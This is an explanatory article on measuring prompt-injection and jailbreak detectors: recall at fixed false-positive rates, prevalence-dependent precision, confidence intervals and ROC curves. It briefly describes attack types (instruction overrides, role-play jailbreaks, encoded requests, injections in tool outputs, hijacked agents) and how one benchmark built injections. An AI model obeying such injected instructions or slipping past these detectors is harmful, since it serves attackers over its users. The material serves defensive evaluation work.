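# Reporting guardrail detectors at fixed false-positive rates: recall curves, bootstrap intervals and small attack categories

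## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A guardrail detector is a classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a large language model. It scores each input for how likely it is to be an attack or forbidden content, and flags those whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Companies use detectors because some users try to get help with weapons or malware, and because models now work through web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote. Every detector flags some harmless inputs and misses some attacks. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the share of attacks that a detector flags at a threshold where it also flags a small, stated share of harmless inputs, such as 1%.

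### What a detector receives and returns

*Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation page for a small downloadable detector, describes jailbreaks as malicious instructions meant to override a model's safety features. In a prompt injection, by contrast, untrusted text from a user or third party enters the model's input and makes the model carry out instructions its developer never intended. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email assistant that receives a hostile message and then sends spam without its user's approval.

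Meta's detector gives a string of text a score, which it uses to label the text "benign" or "malicious". In Meta's sample code, a plain greeting scores 0.001, and a prompt telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions scores 1.000. The detector can process only 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Anyone measuring such a detector has to decide whether to count segments or whole prompts, because the error rates differ. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors on different segments are independent, a harmless prompt of ten segments has a 9.6% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

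Other detectors accept more than a user's message. OpenAI's moderation models for developers take text and images, and they can score a model's response along with the prompt. They also cover the arguments a model passes to outside tools and the outputs it gets back, but not the tools' names or descriptions. They return one overall flag, plus a yes-or-no verdict and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files, so content the user never typed can set off a flag.

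Some responses look harmless until you see the prompt. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built an "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the response together with the prompt as the model writes. For a detector like this, the "input" in the definitions below is the whole exchange.

Many guardrails are language models that answer with a verdict token instead of a number. The usual way to get a score for thresholding is to take the probability that the model assigns to its first output token. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails adapted to a local linguistic context, uses this method.

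### What the threshold does

Jacob and colleagues ran PromptGuard, an earlier Meta detector, on their own benchmark at three thresholds, using the same test inputs each time.

| Threshold | Share of attacks flagged | Share of benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of rates that a detector has at one threshold. Plotting the pairs for every threshold gives the recall–FPR curve. Both rates fall as the threshold rises, since a stricter threshold can only remove flags. Moving from 0.5 to 0.999 removed well under half of the false alarms, because 1.8% of the benign inputs had scores above 0.999. A score that high on this detector is a poor guide to the actual probability of an attack. The score ranks inputs, and the threshold sets the cutoff in that ranking.

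A threshold also applies to only one version of one detector. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies that rely on the category scores may need recalibration.

### What happens to a flagged input

In the simplest arrangement, which Jacob and colleagues describe, the detector checks each query before it reaches the model. Queries it classifies as benign reach the model unchanged, and flagged queries get a refusal.

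Commercial systems have more options. According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop a request before the model produces any output or partway through its answer. The refusal usually names the policy area, and developers can have the same request sent to another Claude model. The page acknowledges that legitimate cybersecurity or life-sciences work can trigger these refusals. OpenAI recommends that developers use its scores as signals for their own policies, which might mean filtering the content or sending it to a human reviewer, rather than as an automatic block.

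A flag may also lead only to a second check. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that needed little computation screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. Because the first classifier's flags caused no refusals, it could flag far more harmless traffic than the second. A false-positive rate of 10% would be intolerable in a detector that refuses everything it flags, but here it only adds some computation. A published rate for such a system is hard to interpret without knowing which stage it describes. In the definitions that follow, "flagged" means only that the score reached the threshold, whatever the system then does.

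### Counting the errors

To measure a detector, an evaluator needs a test set in which every input already has a label, attack or benign. Comparing the labels with the detector's decisions at one threshold gives four counts:

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Benign** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

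A detector can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a missed attack, and a false positive is a false alarm. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the standard formulas for recall, precision and specificity. Specificity is the share of benign inputs that the detector correctly leaves alone, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity.

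| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attacks that the detector flags |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of benign inputs that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged inputs that are attacks |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | Share of all inputs that are attacks |
| Support, for recall | TP + FN | Number of attacks behind the figure |

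Recall is also called the true-positive rate (TPR). Support is the number of examples in the relevant class, so the support for a false-positive rate is the number of benign inputs, FP + TN.

It is easy to use the wrong denominator when calculating these rates, so it helps to work through a published result that includes its counts. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its detector flagged 1 of 238 benign inputs and missed 6 of 369 violations on previously unseen test data. It therefore caught 363 violations, which gives a recall of 363 of 369 (98.4%), an FPR of 1 of 238 (0.42%) and a precision of 363 of 364 (99.7%). All three match the published rates. Prevalence in this test set is 369 of 607, or 60.8%. A second false alarm would have doubled the FPR, which is clear from the counts but not from the percentages.

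Some test sets can't be used to compute all of these measures. One of the test sets in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper that introduces a compact guardrail model, consists of 156 requests that are all injection attempts. A false-positive rate (FPR) can't be computed without benign inputs, and the paper reports only recall for attack-only sets. Jacob and colleagues' chatbot conversations were all benign, so they could be used to compute an FPR but not recall.

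Recall is undefined when there are no positive examples, and precision is undefined when the detector flags nothing. In both cases, the *precision_recall_fscore_support* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns 0 by default and raises a warning, according to the library's documentation. A results table built from this output could therefore show 0% recall for an attack category that had no examples.

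Prevalence varies a great deal between test sets. It was 60.8% in *COGNIT-Guard*, but only 6.5% of the 945 model responses in one part of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* were harmful. Prevalence in live traffic may differ from both figures, and precision depends on prevalence even when recall and FPR stay fixed.

All of these formulas assume that the labels are correct. Anglin points out that labels usually come from people, who make mistakes, and that even experts can reasonably disagree. What counts as benign also depends on the detector's purpose. Jacob and colleagues count a query as benign if it contains no prompt injection, even if it is toxic or breaks a provider's rules in some other way. A detector built to catch toxic language would need different labels for the same queries, so comparing its false-positive rate with that of an injection detector on one set of labels would be of little use.

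### An invented test set

In the following invented example, a detector applies one threshold to a test set of 2,000 benign prompts and 1,000 attacks.

The attacks fall into five categories. Direct overrides tell the model to disregard its instructions. Role-play jailbreaks ask it to answer as a character without restrictions. Encoded attacks hide the request in a cipher or an encoding such as base64. Injections in tool outputs are instructions planted in material that a tool returns, such as a web page. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages, and each conversation counts as one attack.

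| Invented test set | Inputs (support) | Flagged | Not flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 600 | 540 | 60 | 90.0% recall |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 250 | 190 | 60 | 76.0% recall |
| Encoded attacks | 100 | 46 | 54 | 46.0% recall |
| Injections in tool outputs | 38 | 12 | 26 | 31.6% recall |
| Multi-turn attacks | 12 | 12 | 0 | 100.0% recall |
| **All attacks** | **1,000** | **800** | **200** | **80.0% recall** |
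| **Benign prompts** | **2,000** | **20** | **1,980** | **1.0% FPR** |

The four counts for the invented test set are 800 true positives, 200 false negatives, 20 false positives and 1,980 true negatives. From them:

- Recall = 800 / 1,000 = 80%
- FPR = 20 / 2,000 = 1%
- Precision = 800 / 820 = 97.6%
- Prevalence = 1,000 / 3,000 = 33.3%

This detector's performance is usually written as 80% recall at 1% FPR. Only recall has a separate value for each attack category, because benign prompts don't belong to any of them. The same 20 false alarms therefore apply to all five rows, and encoded attacks have no false-positive rate of their own.

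With these invented counts, a few wrong labels can also change the FPR much more than recall. If five of the 20 flagged benign prompts were attacks the labellers had missed, correcting them would lower the FPR from 20 of 2,000 (1%) to 15 of 1,995 (0.75%). Recall would rise only from 800 of 1,000 (80%) to 805 of 1,005 (80.1%).

### Why a measured rate varies

The 80% recall was measured on 1,000 particular attacks. A second evaluator who drew another 1,000 from the same source would get a few more or fewer prompts that are hard for this detector, and would measure a slightly different recall for the same detector. Anglin describes a reported metric as a point estimate, an approximation of the value one would find with unlimited labelled examples.

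In the invented test set, if the detector's true recall over the whole source is exactly 80% and the evaluator draws each attack independently, the detector catches an average of 800 of the 1,000 attacks. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 13, so measured recalls of 79% and 81% would both be unremarkable. If the true FPR is 1%, the 2,000 benign prompts produce an average of 20 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. One sample could easily have 16 false alarms and the next 24, giving measured FPRs of 0.8% and 1.2%. Relative to its size, measured FPR varies much more than measured recall, even though it is calculated from twice as many examples, because the detector flags so few benign prompts.

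A confidence interval expresses this variation as a range around the measured rate. The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute the range. If evaluators drew many test sets from the same source and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is the method's coverage, which for some methods is well below 95%. The evaluator cannot know whether any single interval contains the true rate.

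Intervals narrow as the number of positive examples grows. In an example from Anglin, a classifier finds 264 of 300 positive texts, a recall of 88%, and a standard method gives a 95% interval from 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30 positive texts and the same recall, the interval runs from 71.9% to 95.5%. In an informal search of the psychology literature, Anglin found that fewer than half of the articles reporting metrics such as recall for large language models gave any measure of uncertainty.

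An evaluator also has to state which quantity the interval estimates. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a system's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar items. Intervals for the wider population are larger because they account for chance in the selection of items. If a detector always returns the same score for the same input, its performance on the fixed set has no sampling uncertainty. On the invented test set, the detector would flag the same 800 of the 1,000 attacks on every run. A developer deciding whether to deploy it needs the wider interval, which also applies to attacks outside the test set, provided that future attacks resemble those in the test.

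## Why precision changes when the share of attacks changes

In the invented test set, 97.6% of the flagged prompts are attacks. That figure would be much lower for a live chatbot, because one in three test prompts is an attack and the share in live traffic is far smaller. Jacob and colleagues treat chatbot conversations as almost free of prompt injections, since users have little reason to attack themselves. Most of the detector's flags could then be false alarms, even if its recall and FPR stayed the same.

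### The formula

Suppose N inputs reach the detector. It flags recall × prevalence × N attacks and FPR × (1 − prevalence) × N benign inputs. Precision is the number of flagged attacks divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to one million inputs, using the invented detector's 80% recall and 1% FPR.

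| Prevalence (invented) | Attacks flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3, as in the test set | 266,667 | 6,667 | 97.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in the last two rows because nearly all the traffic is benign in both. The number of attacks falls by a factor of ten, so precision falls too.

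Dividing flagged attacks by flagged benign inputs gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

attacks caught per false alarm = (recall / FPR) × (attacks per benign input)

The hypothetical detector is 80 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign prompt. The test set has one attack for every two benign prompts, so the detector catches 40 attacks per false alarm. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack, it raises about 12 false alarms for each attack it catches.

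Precision falls by similar amounts for real detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, calculates the precision of two fine-tuned models at fixed thresholds. When the traffic goes from 9 benign inputs per injection to 999, precision drops from 89.3% to 7.0% for one model and from 81.3% to 3.8% for the other. Both models rank injections above benign inputs almost perfectly on the benchmark's own data.

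*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares the formula behind those figures with measured results, using one detector on three pools of data named after US economic announcements. In two of the pools, prevalence was 100% and 82%, and precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, prevalence was 10.5% and measured precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third pool, whereas assuming the 95.5% average would have overestimated precision by 422%. The prediction used the recall measured in the third pool, so it was not made entirely in advance, but it does show how much of the drop prevalence can explain.

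### Precision can favour the worse detector

A second invented detector catches only 100 of the 1,000 attacks and flags 2 of the 2,000 benign prompts. Its precision is 100 / 102, or 98.0%, slightly higher than the original detector's 97.6%, but it misses 900 attacks, compared with 200 for the original.

This cautious detector has 10% recall at 0.1% FPR, so it flags attacks at 100 times the rate of benign prompts, compared with 80 times for the original. Its precision is therefore higher at every prevalence, and a more realistic test set would not correct the ranking. It might be the original detector with a stricter threshold, so someone who chose between the two on precision alone might only be choosing a threshold, while ignoring how many attacks each one misses.

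The problem disappears when both detectors have the same FPR, because the one with higher recall then also has higher precision at any given share of attacks. Ranking detectors by recall at 1% FPR therefore gives the same order as ranking them by precision at 1% FPR, and nobody has to guess the share of attacks.

### F1 inherits the problem

Many papers combine precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

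F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so it penalises the cautious detector's low recall. But because F1 depends on precision, it also changes with the share of attacks.

| Prevalence (invented) | Precision, original | Precision, cautious | F1, original | F1, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
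| 1 in 3 | 97.6% | 98.0% | 87.9% | 18.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The original detector's F1 falls from 87.9% to 13.6% at one attack per 1,000 inputs, with no change in what it flags. At one per 10,000, the cautious detector overtakes it on F1. Two evaluators could test the same pair of detectors correctly and still recommend different ones because their test sets contained different shares of attacks.

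A high share of attacks can also make a useless detector look good. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a preprint from the detector's vendor, reports results on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. One check shuffles the labels at random, so that a prompt's label is unrelated to its content. With shuffled labels, F1 was still 84.44%, while AUC, a measure of ranking on which chance is 0.5, was 0.5146.

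That number follows from prevalence alone. A detector that flags everything has 100% recall, and its precision equals the prevalence, p. Its F1 is then 2p / (1 + p), which is 84.44% when p is about 73%. So about 73% of the test set was attacks, and flagging every prompt was enough to get that score. The same tactic gives an F1 of 50% on the invented test set and 0.2% when one input in 1,000 is an attack.

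Goehausen and Sousa ran the check to find out whether their results depended on the detector recognising individual test prompts, and they read the chance-level scores as evidence against this. They describe scoring the detector's existing verdicts against the shuffled labels. Their recall and FPR at the default threshold imply that the detector flags about 73% of inputs, so their own formula for chance gives an F1 of roughly 73%. But the F1 they report exactly matches the score for flagging every input, which suggests that the detector flagged everything in that run.

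The preprint's main result, an F1 of 97.4% at 1% FPR, is only 13 points above the control of flagging every prompt. The 99.6% precision reported with it would fall to about 9% if recall and FPR stayed the same but one in 1,000 inputs were an attack.

### The argument's origin in intrusion detection

Security researchers studied this problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes it for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. "Base rate" is another name for prevalence, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging how likely an alarm is to be correct. The paper uses the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

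The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small site with a few tens of workstations. Axelsson assumed that the site produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the prevalence of intrusion records was 20 in a million. He grouped the records into events of ten, which gave 100,000 events a day, and calculated the Bayesian detection rate, his term for precision.

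| Recall | FPR per event | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Reducing recall by almost a third lowers precision by eight percentage points. Raising the FPR a hundredfold, to a level that still sounds low, gives a security officer about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be. He also thought that an officer in this position would soon ignore every alarm. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this and relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. He acknowledged that the number of intrusions was his own guess.

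Twenty years later, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) still found the base-rate fallacy in 10% of the 30 papers they reviewed from leading security conferences. More than half of the papers used performance measures that were at least partly unsuited to the application. In their example, a detector catches 99% of attacks at 1% FPR, which looks excellent on a recall–FPR curve, but with 100 benign inputs for each attack, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

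Arp and colleagues nevertheless recommend precision and recall for detecting rare events, because a recall–FPR curve can hide how many false alarms an operator will face. This seems to conflict with reporting recall at a fixed FPR. But they add that precision is misleading when attacks make up too large a share of the test set. Guardrail test sets usually have this problem, with attack shares of 60.8% in *COGNIT-Guard* and about 73% in *GATE AI*. Precision measured on such test sets is a poor guide to the operator's workload, whereas recall and FPR let an operator calculate it.

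Jacob and colleagues applied this reasoning to prompt-injection detectors and set thresholds for FPRs as low as 0.05%. Their best detector caught 94.8% of attacks at 1% FPR and 65.3% at 0.1%. If one in 1,000 inputs is an attack, the formula gives it a precision of about 9% at 1% FPR and 40% at 0.1%. Whether the higher precision justifies losing nearly 30 percentage points of recall depends on what happens to a flagged input.

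### When recall and FPR carry over

An evaluator computes recall from attacks alone and FPR from benign inputs alone. Adding another million benign prompts of the same kind therefore does not change recall, and changes FPR only through sampling error. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that when only the share of positives varies, precision depends on that share but recall and FPR do not. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) states that class imbalance does not affect the recall–FPR curve "in the population limit", meaning with unlimited data.

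This assumes that live attacks and live benign inputs each resemble those in the test set, with the same mix of types. If every live attack on the invented detector were encoded, its recall would be 46% instead of 80%, even if attacks were as common as in the test set.

Precision depends just as much on what the benign class contains. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors on records of what AI agents did, some of them after an attacker had taken control. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of hijackings, one simple detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign records, 21.8% of records of failed attacks, and 38.7% of "hard negatives" (harmless examples that are easily mistaken for attacks). If 2% of records were hijackings and the detector did catch 80% of them, its precision would be about 12% with only ordinary records as negatives, and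 about 4% with only hard ones. The study's own mix gave 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. An operator whose traffic has a different mix needs to measure a new FPR before using the formula.

### What precision is good for

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that reviewers will find to be attacks. At one million inputs a day and one attack per 1,000, the hypothetical detector sends 10,790 inputs to review, of which 800 are attacks. If each reviewer can check 500 flags a day, the operator needs about 22 reviewers, and each will find roughly 37 attacks a day. Readers can't work out this workload from the 1% FPR alone, because it also depends on the traffic.

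For a detector that refuses requests automatically, FPR is closer than precision to what users experience. At a 1% FPR, one harmless request in a hundred is refused, however many attackers are active that day. Precision still matters to the operator, who has to decide whether the attacks stopped justify the refusals. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar point that, for defences against impersonation, more false alarms may be acceptable when they trigger a call back before a large money transfer than when they block routine calls.

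Once a detector is live, precision is the easiest of these figures to measure. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged inputs, and the share that are attacks estimates precision, with no need to know prevalence. They cannot estimate recall from this sample because it contains none of the attacks the detector missed.

Before deployment, an evaluator can restate a test set's precision for any prevalence. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a formula that works from the counts. It multiplies the true positives by the real prevalence divided by the test prevalence, multiplies the false positives by the corresponding ratio for benign inputs, and then computes precision as usual. For the invented test set at one attack per 1,000:

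- Weighted true positives = 800 × (0.001 / 0.3333) = 2.4
- Weighted false positives = 20 × (0.999 / 0.6667) = 29.97
- Precision = 2.4 / (2.4 + 29.97) = 7.4%

The same paper suggests plotting the result against prevalence on a logarithmic scale. Operators seldom know their prevalence well, so a curve or a range is less misleading than a single figure. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range and stating the assumed base rate. If the invented detector's operator believes that between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 inputs are attacks, precision lies between 3.8% and 13.8%.

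An operator can also raise the share of attacks in what the detector examines. The same paper suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, where that share is larger, though this leaves everything else unchecked.

### Estimating prevalence by sampling

When attacks are rare, the share of live inputs that the detector flags is a poor guide to prevalence. The invented detector flags 1.08% of inputs when one in 1,000 is an attack and 1.01% when one in 10,000 is. The operator could not tell these situations apart, because the difference is 0.07 percentage points and an FPR measured on 2,000 benign prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.22 points.

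Someone has to label a sample of the traffic, including inputs the detector did not flag. A simple random sample is inefficient because, at one attack per 1,000 inputs, labelling 10,000 finds only about ten attacks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest gets more information from each label. Pinterest estimates the share of a day's views that go to content breaking a given policy, and the method would also suit prompts.

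Each day the system draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Even items with the lowest scores have some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled items against the written policy. The system weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability, so an item ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. The risk scores affect only which items get labels, so if they become less accurate, the estimate becomes noisier, but the weighting still keeps the selection from biasing it.

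A simplified version of this method, applied to the invented detector, shows why the weights matter. Out of a million inputs, the operator labels one in ten of the 10,790 flagged and one in 100 of the 989,210 unflagged. Labellers find 80 attacks in the flagged sample and 2 in the unflagged one. The raw sample has 82 attacks in 10,971 inputs, or 0.75%. Weighting gives an estimate of 80 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 1,000 attacks in a million, or 0.1%. The interval around this estimate matters as much as the estimate itself, because a single extra attack in the unflagged sample would have raised the estimate by a tenth.

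Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas at Pinterest, using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual prevalence figures confidential. In their simulation, the setting that relied most heavily on the scores, of those they tried, gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as their standard one, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

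The labeller is itself a classifier, so rare violations cause it the same trouble as any detector. Suppose it recognises 90% of violations and wrongly labels 0.1% of acceptable items as violations. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, it will report 0.19%, nearly double, because about half of the violations it reports are mistakes. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

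true prevalence = (measured prevalence − labeller's FPR) / (labeller's recall − labeller's FPR)

People relabel a random part of the same sample to estimate the labeller's two error rates. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when the labeller's estimated FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when its disagreement with human labels grows large enough to be mistaken for a real trend.

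The correction is only as accurate as those error rates. In the example above, correcting the measured 0.19% with a labeller FPR of 0.1% recovers the true prevalence of 0.1%. If the relabelling had given an FPR of 0.15%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.044%, and the invented detector's estimated precision would fall from 7.4% to 3.4%.

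## Building and comparing recall–FPR curves

An operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand benign inputs learns little from a recall measured at 1% FPR. The recall–FPR curve, which most papers call the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, shows recall at every FPR. An evaluator can draw one for any detector that returns scores, using only the labelled test set.

### From scores to a curve

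For each target FPR, the evaluator does the following:

1. Sort the benign scores from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply the target FPR by the number of benign inputs. The result, k, is the number of false alarms allowed.
3. Set the threshold at the kth highest benign score.
4. Count the attacks that score at or above the threshold, and divide by the total number of attacks.

For 1% FPR on the invented test set, k is 20. The threshold is the 20th highest benign score, and 800 of the 1,000 attacks reach it. Repeating the steps for other target FPRs gives more points on the detector's curve.

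| Target FPR (invented) | Benign prompts flagged, of 2,000 | Attacks flagged, of 1,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 550 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 760 | 76% |
| 1% | 20 | 800 | 80% |
| 1.5% | 30 | 830 | 83% |
| 5% | 100 | 920 | 92% |

The full curve uses every distinct score as a threshold. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged benign prompt raises the FPR by 0.05 percentage points, and each newly flagged attack raises recall by 0.1 percentage points.

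The curve also shows that the invented cautious detector, with 10% recall at 0.1% FPR, cannot be the original one with a stricter threshold, because the original catches 55% of attacks at that FPR.

In step 3, more than one threshold can give the same FPR. Suppose the 20th highest benign score is 0.93 and the 21st is 0.91. Any threshold above 0.91 and up to 0.93 flags exactly 20 benign prompts, but a threshold of 0.92 also catches attacks that score 0.92, which a threshold of 0.93 misses. The choice matters most at very low FPRs, where neighbouring benign scores can be far apart. Evaluators should use the same rule to choose the threshold for every detector they compare.

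### The logarithmic axis

On a linear axis from 0% to 100%, all FPRs up to 1% fit into the first hundredth of the plot's width. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. The recall axis stays linear.

A logarithmic axis cannot include zero, so the lowest FPR that can be plotted for the invented test set is 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 benign prompts. If some attacks score higher than every benign prompt, the evaluator has to report recall at zero false alarms separately.

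### Ties, interpolation and targets out of reach

Inputs with identical scores cross the threshold together. Suppose the 14 highest-scoring benign prompts in the invented test set had distinct scores and the next 12 were tied. Lowering the threshold to the tied score would raise the FPR from 0.7% to 1.3%, so no threshold would give 1%. The evaluator could report the recall at 0.7% FPR, labeled as such, or interpolate between the two points.

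Linear interpolation corresponds to flagging a random fraction of the tied inputs. If the system flags half of them, it flags 20 benign prompts on average, and its expected recall is halfway between the two measured values. The interpolation must be linear in FPR itself, because a straight line on a logarithmic plot usually gives a higher recall than random flagging would achieve.

Jacob and colleagues used interpolation to look for a threshold whose measured FPR was within 25% of the target, and if that failed, they searched by repeatedly halving the range. Their "1% FPR" can therefore mean anything from 0.75% to 1.25%. Their own detector caught 87.8% of attacks at 0.5% FPR and 94.8% at 1%. Interpolating between these points suggests that its recall would be about 3.5 points lower at 0.75% FPR than at 1%.

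In their main comparison, three of the seven detectors missed at least one target FPR at every threshold below 1.0, and the researchers entered recall as 0% in those cases. One of these detectors caught 31.5% of attacks at 0.1% FPR but was listed at 0% for 0.05% FPR. The most likely cause is a group of benign inputs tied at or very near the maximum score. Reporting the lowest FPR a detector can reach, and its recall there, would be more informative than a zero.

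A test set can also be too small for a low target FPR. With 500 benign prompts, one false alarm gives an FPR of 0.2%, so an evaluator cannot report recall at 0.1% unless the threshold allows no false alarms.

### Curves that cross

Detector A is the original invented detector, and detector B is a second invented one with 70% recall at 1% FPR and 96% at 5%. A's recall is ten points higher than B's at 1% FPR but four points lower at 5%, so their curves must cross in between. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at about 4% FPR, while straight lines on the logarithmic plot put it at about 3.2%. Two points for B are not enough to locate it more precisely.

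Neither detector is better overall, so the operator needs to choose an FPR before choosing a detector. The recall–FPR frontier is the highest recall that any detector in the comparison reaches at each FPR. Here it follows A's curve up to the crossing and B's curve after it. Adding a third detector could only raise the frontier or leave it unchanged.

An operator with both detectors can sometimes do better than the frontier by choosing between them at random. Suppose the system tosses a coin for each input and uses either A at 1.5% FPR or B at 5%:

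- FPR = (1.5% + 5%) / 2 = 3.25%
- Recall = (83% + 96%) / 2 = 89.5%

At 3.25% FPR, linear interpolation gives A a recall of 87.5% and B about 84.6%. Using a biased coin to choose between the two operating points would reach any other point on the straight line between them. Joining the outermost points with straight lines gives the convex hull, the best recall achievable at each FPR by choosing randomly among the measured operating points.

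Few operators would want to run a system that chooses between detectors by coin toss. The same prompt might pass one day and fail the next, and an attacker whose prompt only one detector catches could try again. The hull is more useful as a benchmark for combining detectors. If a rule that uses both scores, such as flagging inputs with a high average, doesn't beat the hull, it does no better than choosing between the detectors at random.

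### Why AUC says little about low false-positive rates

AUC is the area under the recall–FPR curve, with FPR on a linear scale. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

FPRs up to 1% make up one hundredth of the width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Two invented extremes show what this allows:

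- One detector gives 2% of benign prompts higher scores than any attack, but ranks every attack above the other 98%. Its AUC is 0.98, and its recall at 1% FPR is zero.
- Another ranks 80% of attacks above every benign prompt and scatters the remaining 20% at random among the benign prompts. Its AUC is 0.90, and its recall at 1% FPR is about 80%.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) argue, for the same reason, that AUC and similar measures do not show whether a detector is usable under a strict limit on false alarms. They add that overconfident scores can leave attacks below a conservative threshold even when the detector ranks inputs well on average. This overconfidence is a problem for anyone who fixes a threshold such as 0.5 in advance, but it does not affect recall at 1% FPR. The recall–FPR curve depends only on the order of a two-class detector's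 scores, which the usual corrections do not change.

### The PromptShield study

Jacob and colleagues (2025) show how far AUC and low-FPR recall can diverge on real detectors. They built a benchmark from chatbot conversations, which they treat as benign, and requests from applications that combine a developer's prompt with outside text. They created attacks by inserting instructions into the application requests. Some insertions added a new task, some told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and some supplied a fake answer to the original task so that the model would move on to the attacker's task.

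The PromptShield paper introduces detectors of the same name, trained on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. The evaluation used about 24,000 items from separate datasets, in which the phrases that introduce the injected instructions were worded differently from those in training. It compared two versions of PromptShield with five existing detectors, using a separate threshold for each detector at each target FPR.

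| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | out of reach |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 3.4% | out of reach | out of reach |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | out of reach |
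| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

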